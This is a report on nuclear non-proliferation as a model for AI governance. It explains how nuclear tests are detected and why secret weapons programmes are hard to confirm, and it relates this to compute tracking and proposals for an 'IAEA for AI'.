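# Nuclear non-proliferation as a model for AI governance: detecting use and confirming development

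## What the comparison claims

Nuclear non-proliferation is the effort to keep more states or groups from acquiring nuclear weapons. It relies mainly on a 1968 treaty, which nearly every state has joined, and on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. Since 2023, the heads of AI companies and the Secretary-General of the United Nations have pointed to this arrangement as a possible model for governing AI. The rough idea is that states could agree on limits for the most powerful AI systems and send inspectors to check that everyone complies.

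AI governance modelled on nuclear non-proliferation inherits one of its difficulties. A nuclear explosion is very hard to hide, but a secret programme to build a bomb is much easier to hide, and a state that has given up the bomb has no single object it can show to prove it. In this report, verification asymmetry means that outsiders can readily detect the use of a weapon but can only infer that a secret programme has succeeded or that none exists. Monitoring means gathering evidence about what a state or company is doing, and verification means judging from that evidence whether it is keeping an agreement.

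### The bargain of 1968

In the early 1960s, most forecasters expected nuclear weapons to spread. President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s, according to a 2023 Asterisk essay by Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy. An American proposal for international oversight of atomic energy had failed in the first years of the Cold War. But neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted a world with twenty nuclear powers, and from 1965 they negotiated in Geneva over a narrower deal.

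The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, has eleven articles and divides states into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

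The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them (Article I). The other parties promise not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire them (Article II), and they accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities (Article III). Safeguards are the inspections and bookkeeping the agency uses to check where that material is. The non-nuclear-weapon states get two things in return. Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits parties that have the technology to sharing it. Article VI commits all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

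The exchange is lopsided because only the states without weapons must accept safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals and do not have to let the IAEA inspect them. Leaving the treaty is also fairly easy, since a party can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The parties nonetheless agreed in 1995 to keep the treaty in force indefinitely.

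People who recommend the treaty as a model usually cite its 191 signatories and the fact that only nine countries have nuclear weapons: the five recognised by the treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Inspection deserves less credit for this than it might seem. Robichaud describes the early treaty as a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier"; France and China stayed out at first, as did several states with active weapons programmes. In his account, the number of nuclear states stayed low mainly because most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb. Alliance guarantees, export controls, sanctions and a growing norm against acquisition all encouraged that decision.

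### Two kinds of nuclear verification

The IAEA is older than the treaty. It grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and its job is still both to promote nuclear energy and to check that nobody turns it to military use. Inspectors mainly track fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs. If a state has declared all its fissile material and inspectors can account for it, the state has none left to build a bomb from.

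Writers on AI often treat this as the whole of nuclear verification. Panda and McKeon, two nuclear policy specialists writing for people who design checks for AI, object in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) that there are two major kinds and that AI writers conflate them. The IAEA does the first kind, which they call *intra*-state. It looks inside a country's civilian programme and tries to detect, in good time, any diversion of enough material to matter for a weapon. In the second kind, *inter*-state verification, rivals agree on a limit, such as a ceiling on weapons or a ban on tests, and each judges whether what it observes of the other fits the agreement.

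Verification between rivals has no standard form, and Panda and McKeon give two extremes. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of ground-launched missiles, allowed very intrusive inspection. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies on the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of sensors that works entirely from a distance.

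For AI, the distinction determines who inspects whom. A rule that no company in, say, Brazil or Norway may train a model beyond some size resembles the IAEA's work, in which an outside body examines a civilian industry in a state that has promised to abstain. In a deal between the United States and China, both sides would already have advanced AI and neither would promise to do without it. They would instead hold each other to a limit, as the superpowers did with missiles. The name "IAEA for AI" fits the first scheme but is slightly misleading for the second. Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to good nuclear verification were more political than technical, both at home and abroad.

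### Four questions

The treaty's wording contains the asymmetry, since Article IX classifies states by an event that others could observe, an explosion before a certain date, while Article II forbids manufacture, which others mostly cannot observe. The treaty also does not define the point at which work towards a bomb becomes manufacture, and Robichaud notes that a state can honour its obligations while coming "a screw's turn" from a finished weapon.

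The same split runs through the nuclear record, where outsiders have faced four questions of rising difficulty.

*Was a weapon used?* After Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 nobody had to ask.

Countries test nuclear weapons on ground they control, often in remote areas, so others need instruments to detect the tests. They have had such instruments for most of the nuclear age. In 1949, an American intelligence report put the most likely date for a first Soviet weapon at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at 1950. The Soviet Union tested one within months of the report, which showed that the analysts had misjudged the programme by years.

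It is hard to tell from a distance whether a state has a nuclear bomb, because a bomb in storage gives instruments very little to record. Israel secretly built one in 1967, according to Robichaud, and has stayed ambiguous about it ever since. South Africa built six warheads and took them apart in 1989. Still, a single good piece of evidence, such as a photograph, a document or a defector who worked on the device, can prove that a bomb exists.

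No single finding can confirm that a country has no nuclear weapon and no weapons programme. An inspector who finds nothing wrong at fifty sites has learned only about those fifty, and must still rule out sites that nobody declared. Under a basic safeguards agreement, the state declares what the agency will see. Iraq had accepted safeguards and still ran a covert weapons programme, which came to light only in 1991.

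The third and fourth questions call for different evidence, though they seem similar. Finding a bomb would answer both, but failing to find one would leave both open. The treaty depends on answering the fourth question every year for more than 180 states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

### Models, weights and compute

An AI model of the kind discussed here is an enormous collection of numbers, called weights, together with a fairly simple program that applies them to the user's input. The developer starts with more or less random weights, runs large amounts of text or other data through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training means repeating these steps a vast number of times, and a training run is the whole computation that produces a model. A frontier model is one at or near the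 limit of what AI can do at the time.

Training consumes compute, meaning processing power, which people count either in chips or in arithmetic operations. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them 40 per cent busy for 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run uses

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

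A developer with a tenth of the chips reaches the same total in a thousand days. A limit on operations is therefore a limit on chips multiplied by time, and someone who can count the chips and monitor how heavily they are used can estimate from outside what a developer could have trained. This makes compute attractive as a counterpart to fissile material. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI. Hatz found that several of the proposals rest on this parallel, and that verification was a dominant theme across those for international bodies and agreements.

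A trained model's weights are a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without training it again. Hatz reports that writers on compute see no direct nuclear parallel for this route to proliferation. Unlike stolen plutonium, stolen weights remain where they were, because the thief takes a copy.

Deployment means putting a model to use. Often this is a public release, which reveals at least that the model exists. In internal deployment, a developer uses a model only within its own organisation, for example to write software or do research, and there is no public event. The easy end of the nuclear list, where an explosion provides proof, therefore has only a partial counterpart in AI. Finding out whether a developer is already using a powerful model may be like finding out whether a state has a bomb in storage.

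### The calls for an "IAEA for AI"

Scholars proposed the IAEA as a model for AI governance before AI companies did; Hatz lists examples from 2019 and 2021. The idea reached a wide public on 22 May 2023, when OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led the company. They wrote that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence, by which they meant future systems far more capable than even human-level AI. Under their proposal, any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and place restrictions on deployment and levels of security. Tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. Companies could start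 voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Models well below the threshold would not need licences or audits, and the agency would leave matters such as what an AI may say to national governments.

OpenAI's scheme requires less than the 1968 treaty in one respect, because no developer has to abstain and all can keep building under inspection. According to the proposal, stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that would not be guaranteed to work. In another respect the scheme requires just as much as the treaty. An authority over "any effort" above a threshold has to know about every such effort, including unreported ones, which raises the fourth question again. Altman repeated the call at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, suggesting a body similar to the IAEA to coordinate regulation, according to AFP's *OpenAI's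 Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026).

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the comparison within weeks of OpenAI's text. On 12 June 2023 he said he would be "favorable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, VOA reported. His request to the Security Council a month later was less specific. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research and does not carry out inspections. He also conceded that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace". By November 2026 he was asking states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework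 with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's account of that appeal, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), does not mention the IAEA.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief executive until August 2026, has been the most hesitant of the three. In October 2023 he proposed starting with something like the IPCC, according to the Guardian article *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (Milmo, 2023). He said an international research centre might come next, and perhaps "one day" an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI systems, but that none of these precedents applied directly.

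Hassabis's detailed plan of July 2026 used a different model. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a standards body based on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. Developers would submit new models about 30 days before launch, at first voluntarily. In private, though, Hassabis likened the proposed body to the IAEA, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Ifeng Tech's *DeepMind CEO pushed for an AI safety body before stepping down* (2026, in Chinese). The resemblance is weak, because a body that tests the models developers submit does not need to search for models they withhold.

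Hassabis also disagreed with OpenAI's text on how to define a frontier model. InternetUA's *Control over the most powerful AI* (2026, in Ukrainian) reports that he would use results on regularly updated tests instead of the amount of training compute. Test results are probably the better guide to what a model can do, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. But they are less useful to an inspector looking for an undeclared project. The inspector can test a model only after learning that it exists and getting access to it, whereas chips and electricity leave some evidence outside the building.

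## Why a nuclear explosion is easy to detect

A nuclear explosion releases the energy of hundreds or thousands of tons of TNT in a fraction of a second, along with radioactive material that natural processes barely produce. The energy spreads through rock, water and air, and some of the radioactive material often escapes. A government cannot keep the ground from shaking, even by testing deep underground at a remote site, and other countries can record the shaking from their own territory without permission.

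Analysts must then establish that something happened, where it happened, whether it was an explosion, whether the explosion was nuclear, and who set it off. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical assessment for the US government, treats these tasks separately because evidence that settles one can be too weak for the next. Much of the argument over whether a network can "detect" a test comes from treating them as one task.

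### Waves in rock

All known nuclear tests since 1980 have taken place underground, so the seismometer is the main instrument for detecting them. It records several kinds of wave. P-waves push and pull the rock along their direction of travel and arrive first. S-waves shear the rock sideways and move at about 60 per cent of the speed of P-waves. Surface waves travel along the top of the ground.

An underground explosion pushes outwards on the rock around it, which makes strong P-waves. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slip past each other, which makes strong S-waves and surface waves. Seismologists compare these waves to tell the two events apart. At long range, they calculate one magnitude from the waves that pass through the body of the Earth and another from the surface waves. A shallow earthquake has a larger surface-wave magnitude than an underground explosion with the same body-wave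 magnitude.

Surface waves from a small event are hard to pick out from background noise, so analysts instead compare P-waves with S-waves at high frequencies, using stations within about 1,600 kilometres. According to the National Research Council, this works for explosions as small as a few tons in some regions. Analysts also use arrival times at several stations to find the position and depth of the source. An event that is definitely deeper than about ten kilometres is unlikely to be an explosion.

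Monitors must distinguish a nuclear explosion from many other seismic events. About 21 events a day exceed magnitude 4 worldwide, and the number rises roughly tenfold for each unit decrease in magnitude. Mines also set off several million tons of chemical explosives a year. But Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998) found that chemical explosions large enough for seismometers to detect were about a hundred times rarer than a simple prediction suggested, so fewer of them can be confused with a nuclear test. Mines usually fire their charges in rapid sequence rather than all at once, which weakens the signal.

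Seismology can distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but it cannot show that the explosion was nuclear, because a large enough chemical explosion would shake the ground in much the same way.

### Sound in water and air

Sound travels so well in a deep layer of the ocean that a handful of underwater microphones can cover most of the world's seas. The National Research Council puts the detection threshold at less than one ton of TNT across most of the open ocean. An underwater explosion also leaves a distinctive repeating pattern, because the gas bubble it creates expands and contracts as it rises. Earthquakes and undersea volcanoes usually sound different. But here too, a chemical explosion and a nuclear one of the same size sound alike.

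Explosions produce infrasound, which is too low for people to hear and travels great distances through the atmosphere. Wind and temperature bend its path, so the same explosion may be easier to detect in January than in April. Infrasound helps locate an explosion in the air and can support the seismic evidence for one near the surface.

American satellites also monitor for nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. Their sensors are built to detect the flash of light, the burst of radio energy and, for explosions in space, the radiation.

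### Particles and gases

Radioactive debris distinguishes a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. Splitting uranium or plutonium atoms creates a characteristic mixture of radioactive isotopes, variants of elements that decay at known rates, which chemical explosives cannot produce. Nuclear reactors also produce these isotopes, but in different proportions, so a laboratory can usually tell from the ratios whether the material came from a reactor or an explosion. The ratios change over time, so chemists can also estimate when the explosion took place.

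Debris from an explosion in the open air is almost impossible to miss. The National Research Council calculates that samplers could still detect it after more than a week, even if it had mixed evenly through the entire atmosphere. When the explosion is underground, most of the solid debris stays there, but gases such as xenon react with almost nothing and can seep out through cracks for weeks or months. The council found that enough xenon may escape for distant stations to measure it in at least half of underground tests near one kiloton or larger.

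In many nuclear tests, no xenon reaches a detector. The wind may also carry a plume between stations and cause them to miss it. Plants that make medical isotopes for hospitals release xenon too, and this background causes a few of the network's most suspicious readings each year. Detecting xenon can confirm a nuclear test, but a test may have taken place even if no xenon is found.

### The first Soviet test

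The United States discovered the first Soviet nuclear test from its debris. In 1947 the US Air Force had taken responsibility for detecting foreign nuclear explosions, and some of its weather aircraft carried paper filters to catch dust. On 3 September 1949 one of these aircraft, flying from Japan to Alaska, brought back a filter with far more radioactivity than normal. Further flights collected more samples as the air drifted east. Chemists found fresh fission products in them and dated the explosion to the last days of August. The Soviet Union had tested on 29 August, in what is now Kazakhstan. President Truman announced the discovery on 23 September.

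American forecasters had done much worse than the chemists, who could analyse debris from the explosion collected on paper. The forecasters had to estimate the progress of a secret programme from fragmentary information. Their favoured date of mid-1953 was nearly four years late, and a CIA memorandum of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the explosion, still gave it as the most probable.

### The International Monitoring System

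In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They did not ban underground tests, partly because the superpowers could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion, but it has never entered into force. According to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network, nine of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect have not done so, including the United States and China.

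The network operates anyway, and 307 of its 337 planned facilities had been certified by February 2026. The plan includes 170 seismic stations, 11 stations for underwater sound, 60 for infrasound, 80 for radioactive particles, and 16 laboratories. Half of the particle stations also measure xenon. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes it on to member states.

The CTBTO publishes lists of events and filters out those that look like earthquakes, but governments decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. Some governments also have their own instruments. The National Research Council judged American monitoring better than the international network, but noted that secrecy limits its use in diplomacy, because a government that wants to convince others needs evidence it can show them.

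North Korea's nuclear tests have been the network's clearest trial. The country tested in 2006, 2009 and 2013, twice in 2016, and again in 2017. The network detected all six explosions, according to a CTBTO (2026) statement by Robert Floyd, the organisation's executive secretary. Their body-wave magnitudes ranged from about 4.1 in 2006 to 6.1 in 2017. Detection of radioactive xenon was less consistent. A station in Canada detected it about two weeks after the 2006 test, no station detected any after the larger 2009 test, and in 2013 it reached a station in Japan nearly eight weeks after the test. Because North Korea had announced the tests, there was little need for xenon to confirm them.

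The filter that screens out earthquakes by comparing surface and body waves did less well than the monitoring stations. The National Research Council reports that it nearly classified North Korea's 2006 and 2009 tests as earthquakes, and the test-ban treaty organisation changed its screening rules in 2010.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure of the monitoring network. That is a good record, but it would not include a test that everyone missed.

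### What one kiloton looks like

The size of the signal depends on the rock as well as on the bomb. For places where P-waves travel well, including eastern Kazakhstan and the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, the National Research Council gives this relation between body-wave magnitude and yield:

m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Here Y is the yield in kilotons, or thousands of tons of TNT. For a one-kiloton test the logarithm is zero, so the magnitude is 4.45. In Nevada, where the rock absorbs more of the energy, the constant is 4.05, and so is the magnitude of a one-kiloton test. The constant is not exact even for a single region. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (Howe, Ekström and Richards, 2020) re-analysed Soviet tests in Kazakhstan and found a constant of 4.55 and a multiplier of 1 instead of 0.75.

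A tester can weaken the seismic signal by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The explosion compresses the air in the cavity and presses more gently on the walls, so less of its energy enters the surrounding rock as waves. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the greatest reduction on record is a factor of 70, in salt, and that the expected factor in hard rock is 20 to 40.

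For magnitudes below 4, the National Research Council replaces the multiplier 0.75 with 1, because testers probably wouldn't bury such a small explosion as deeply as the usual relation implies. With a multiplier of 1, decoupling by a factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by log₁₀ 70, or about 1.85.

| One-kiloton test at a site like Lop Nur | Magnitude | Apparent yield |
|---|---|---|
| No muffling | 4.45 | 1,000 tons |
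| Muffled by a factor of 20 | 3.15 | 50 tons |
| Muffled by a factor of 40 | 2.85 | 25 tons |
| Muffled by a factor of 70 | 2.60 | 14 tons |

In 2007 the network's main seismic stations had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a magnitude 3.4 event in Europe, Asia, North Africa or North America. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold change in amplitude, so the unmuffled test would produce about eleven times the amplitude of a magnitude 3.4 event. All three muffled tests would fall below magnitude 3.4.

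Tests below the detection threshold still have some chance of being detected. A summary from the National Academies, the council's parent body, concludes that even a fully decoupled test in those regions would have to stay below one kiloton to keep the chance of detection at or under 10 per cent. An evader could not be sure of achieving full decoupling. An explosion in a cavity may also leak more xenon, because it does not heat and seal the rock in the same way. Decoupling is therefore a poor way to hide a large test, though it could plausibly hide a small one.

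### The flash of 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light over the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. Nuclear explosions in the air produce a double flash because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball. Vela satellites had already recorded dozens of known tests this way.

The signal was never confirmed as a nuclear explosion. Aircraft found no conclusive debris, and the readings from the satellite's two light sensors differed in a way they had not for earlier tests. A panel of scientists convened by the White House concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not a nuclear explosion and suggested that a small meteoroid might have struck the satellite. Others in the US government disagreed, including the Naval Research Laboratory, which pointed to underwater sound consistent with an explosion in the area. Later researchers have cited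 traces of radioactive iodine in Australian sheep. Many now think it was a test, usually attributed to Israel, perhaps with South Africa's help. Neither country has acknowledged one.

Today's instruments would probably do better. The CTBTO calculated, in figures reproduced by the National Research Council, that 79 stations monitoring the air for radioactive particles, one short of the full network, would have on average about a 97 per cent chance of detecting a one-kiloton explosion in the atmosphere within 14 days. Newer satellites can also check an explosion's flash against its radio pulse. Neither the stations nor the satellites would necessarily reveal whose bomb it was.

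### The signals of June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told a meeting in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to conceal its testing. Liang notes that the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 treaty. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

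The CTBTO answered the same day that its network had detected no event on that date "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave a time of 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and a magnitude of 2.75. The CTBTO then said it had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at that time. Both were far below about 500 tonnes of TNT, the level at which it can identify a probable test, and it could not assess their cause with confidence from those data alone.

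The two statements are compatible, though the second is less reassuring. The network detected a signal, but it was too weak to classify. The 500-tonne level is higher than the council's figures for detection, which are around 90 tons for much of Asia, because identifying an event requires a stronger signal than detecting it.

Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that the signal was anything but a single explosion. Ben Dando, of the Norwegian monitoring organisation NORSAR, was more cautious in Connecticut Public's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He said the ratio of the waves fitted an explosion, but the signal was weak and came from one station in Kazakhstan, so an earthquake remained possible. Dando put the yield at perhaps tens of tons, or hundreds of tons and possibly a kiloton if China had muffled the explosion. The council's relation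 gives similar yields for magnitude 2.75, at about 20 tons unmuffled, 400 to 800 tons with decoupling in hard rock, and 1,400 tons at the record decoupling factor of 70.

Other evidence has not settled the matter. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive for or against the allegation. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's recordings again with a more sensitive method, which compares new signals with the waveforms of past events. The search found 30 small events over three days in a wide area around the site, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during working hours, which suggests mining and other industry. The events were detected automatically, and no analyst had yet reviewed them. The more sensitive method therefore added events that would need explaining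 but did not identify a nuclear test.

A larger signal from the same region, a magnitude 4.8 event near the test site in February 2022, was much easier to interpret. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that its waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests.

Under the treaty, inspectors could investigate a doubtful event by searching an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for gas, disturbed ground and the explosion cavity, but only once the treaty is in force. By September 2026 the United States was raising the suspected tests with China in confidential talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). At the end of that month the United States set off a chemical explosion underground to improve its detection of low-yield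 tests, as reported in The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The public evidence neither proves nor refutes the American claim about 2020, which may also rest on secret intelligence; Yeaw declined to say whether it does.

### Attribution, and what a missing test shows

An underground test is usually easy to attribute because its location points to the state that controls the ground. North Korea also announced its tests, which removed the little doubt that remained. The location of an explosion over the open ocean doesn't identify a state, so the dispute over the 1979 event concerns who was responsible as well as what happened. Debris may show what kind of device exploded, but linking it to a particular state generally takes other intelligence.

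Once analysts have identified a nuclear test and the state that conducted it, they know that the state could build at least one working device. If they detect no test, the country may have no weapons programme, a programme that is not ready to test, or a finished bomb that it never tested, as the United States had when it dropped the uranium design on Hiroshima. Decades of monitoring without a detected explosion are therefore good evidence that a country has not carried out a large test, but weak evidence that it has no bomb.

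## Why a secret weapons programme is hard to confirm

A state still working towards its first bomb has not yet caused a nuclear explosion that seismometers could record. It does need fissile material, and Baker considers obtaining this the hardest step in making a weapon, harder than designing and assembling the device. Uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Inspectors are good at checking material that a state has declared, but states that cheated have mostly used material and buildings they did not declare.

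### Counting declared material

A non-nuclear-weapon state that joins the 1968 treaty signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state must tell the agency about each facility that holds nuclear material, apart from uranium mines, mills and some waste sites. The state must also require operators to keep accounts of the material, and inspectors check these accounts on site.

The accounting works like a shop's stocktaking. For each area of a plant, the operator compares what should be there with what is there:

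material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The result should be exactly zero in a store of sealed fuel assemblies, but it almost never is in a plant that handles liquids and powders, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks in the pipes. Suppose a plant processes 1,000 kilograms of plutonium in a year and its operator can measure the total to within 1 per cent. The accounts could then be out by 10 kilograms, more than enough for a bomb, even if nobody has taken anything. A state could try to hide diversion, the agency's term for removing safeguarded material from peaceful use, within that error.

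Inspectors do much of their work with simple methods, such as counting items, reading serial numbers and tipping cans to test their weight. They also carry radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. If the seals are intact and the film shows nothing unusual, inspectors can rely on the last count without repeating it. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors also compare the building with the floor plans the state has supplied, in case someone has added a room or a way to take material out.

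A determined state could replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection. Visits at random times make borrowing risky. Some operators must also report certain deliveries and keep the material on site for a fixed period, so that an inspector who arrives at short notice can check it.

### Quantities, deadlines and the 90 per cent target

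The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, which would fill less than half a litre as metal. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal parts for a bomb. The detection deadlines in the table come from the glossary's 2001 edition and apply to states where the agency has not ruled out undeclared activities.

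| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a sudden diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | Three months |
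| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The deadlines are meant to provide timely warning, which means detecting a violation early enough for others to act before it has achieved its purpose. They roughly follow the conversion times, but not always. A state that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could have the parts ready in ten days, while the agency's deadline for detecting the diversion is a month. However, the conversion times assume the worst case, in which the state has already built the workshops, tested the process and made every other component.

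The advisory group that submitted the original numbers in 1977 described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Baker reports that some critics think a bomb needs only an eighth to a half of the official quantities. Others argue that modern centrifuges have made the deadlines too generous.

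The agency also decides how likely its checks should be to catch a diversion. For accounting, it sets the "high" level at 90 per cent and the "low" level at 20 per cent, and it uses the high level for the most sensitive material. Inspectors can reach 90 per cent without opening everything. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with a kilogram of plutonium in each, and someone has emptied eight of them. An inspector who opens 50 cans at random has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty can. Raising the chance to 99 per cent would mean opening 86. Someone could also get 8 kilograms by taking 40 grams from every can, which a rough check would miss. Inspectors therefore make quick measurements on many cans and precise ones on a smaller random sample.

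All of this works because the inspector has a list of the 200 cans. The inspector has no equivalent of the 90 per cent figure for an undeclared building.

### Correct is not the same as complete

The IAEA distinguishes between whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning everything on it is where the state says it is, and whether it is complete, meaning nothing is missing from it. Sampling the declared items tests only whether the declaration is correct.

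The comprehensive agreements cover all nuclear material in a country, including material it has failed to declare, so the agency has always had a legal basis for looking for undeclared material, but until the 1990s it mostly did not. Negotiators had designed the system around known facilities, partly because, according to Baker, they expected national intelligence services to find any secret ones. The agency could ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but in practice only if it already had credible evidence of a violation, and it has rarely done so. If a state has only a comprehensive agreement, the agency still does not report that the state has no undeclared facilities.

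The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text dates from 1997. A state that adopts it must report much more, including its uranium mines, its centrifuge workshops and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. A secret enrichment plant needs a source of uranium and centrifuges, so a state hiding one must now also lie about its mines and workshops, which gives inspectors more false statements to detect. Notice for inspections at declared facilities can also fall from 24 hours to two.

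The protocol also lets inspectors ask to visit almost any location in the country and wipe surfaces with a cloth. Enrichment scatters uranium particles too small to see, and a laboratory can measure how enriched they are. But a state may reply that it cannot provide access, in which case it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency nearby or by other means. The protocol is also voluntary. Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, counted 140 states that had accepted it.

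For a state with both agreements, the IAEA can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. It bases this on finding no indication, in all the information available to it, of diversion, misuse at declared sites, or undeclared material anywhere. The agency acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible. It is also slow to reach the conclusion, and for 2021 its evaluation was still open for 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements in force. After drawing the conclusion, the agency may inspect declared facilities less often, so a mistaken conclusion would also weaken the routine checks.

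### Why inspectors need tips

Swipe sampling is useful only if inspectors know which building to sample. Baker examined the four states where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence services. Iran reported its Fordow enrichment plant itself, but reportedly only after discovering that Western services knew about it. In Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers from the UN Security Council after the country lost a war. Baker found no state where the agency's ordinary procedures were the main source of the lead. Almost all of this evidence comes from states without an Additional Protocol in force, so it may understate what the agency can find on its own with the stronger powers the protocol provides.

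Intelligence services have spies, intercepted messages and better satellite pictures, and they follow the trade in specialised equipment. But other governments cannot check their sources and may suspect their motives, so an IAEA laboratory result carries more weight. Usually, a service names a place and inspectors go there to test the claim.

This arrangement depends on governments that have no duty to share anything. They may share a tip late, withhold it, or share one that is wrong.

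### Programmes that inspectors missed

Iraq ran the most serious programme that safeguards failed to detect. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly checked reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre, and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium, in buildings the inspectors did not visit and at sites they did not know about. The inspectors' findings about the fuel were correct but gave outsiders no warning of the enrichment work.

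After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also planned to take safeguarded uranium from a reactor and use it for a bomb. Baker reports that the plan collapsed when the American-led coalition's bombing accidentally destroyed other equipment the plan required. Inspectors uncovered the wider programme only after the war, when they could go wherever they wanted.

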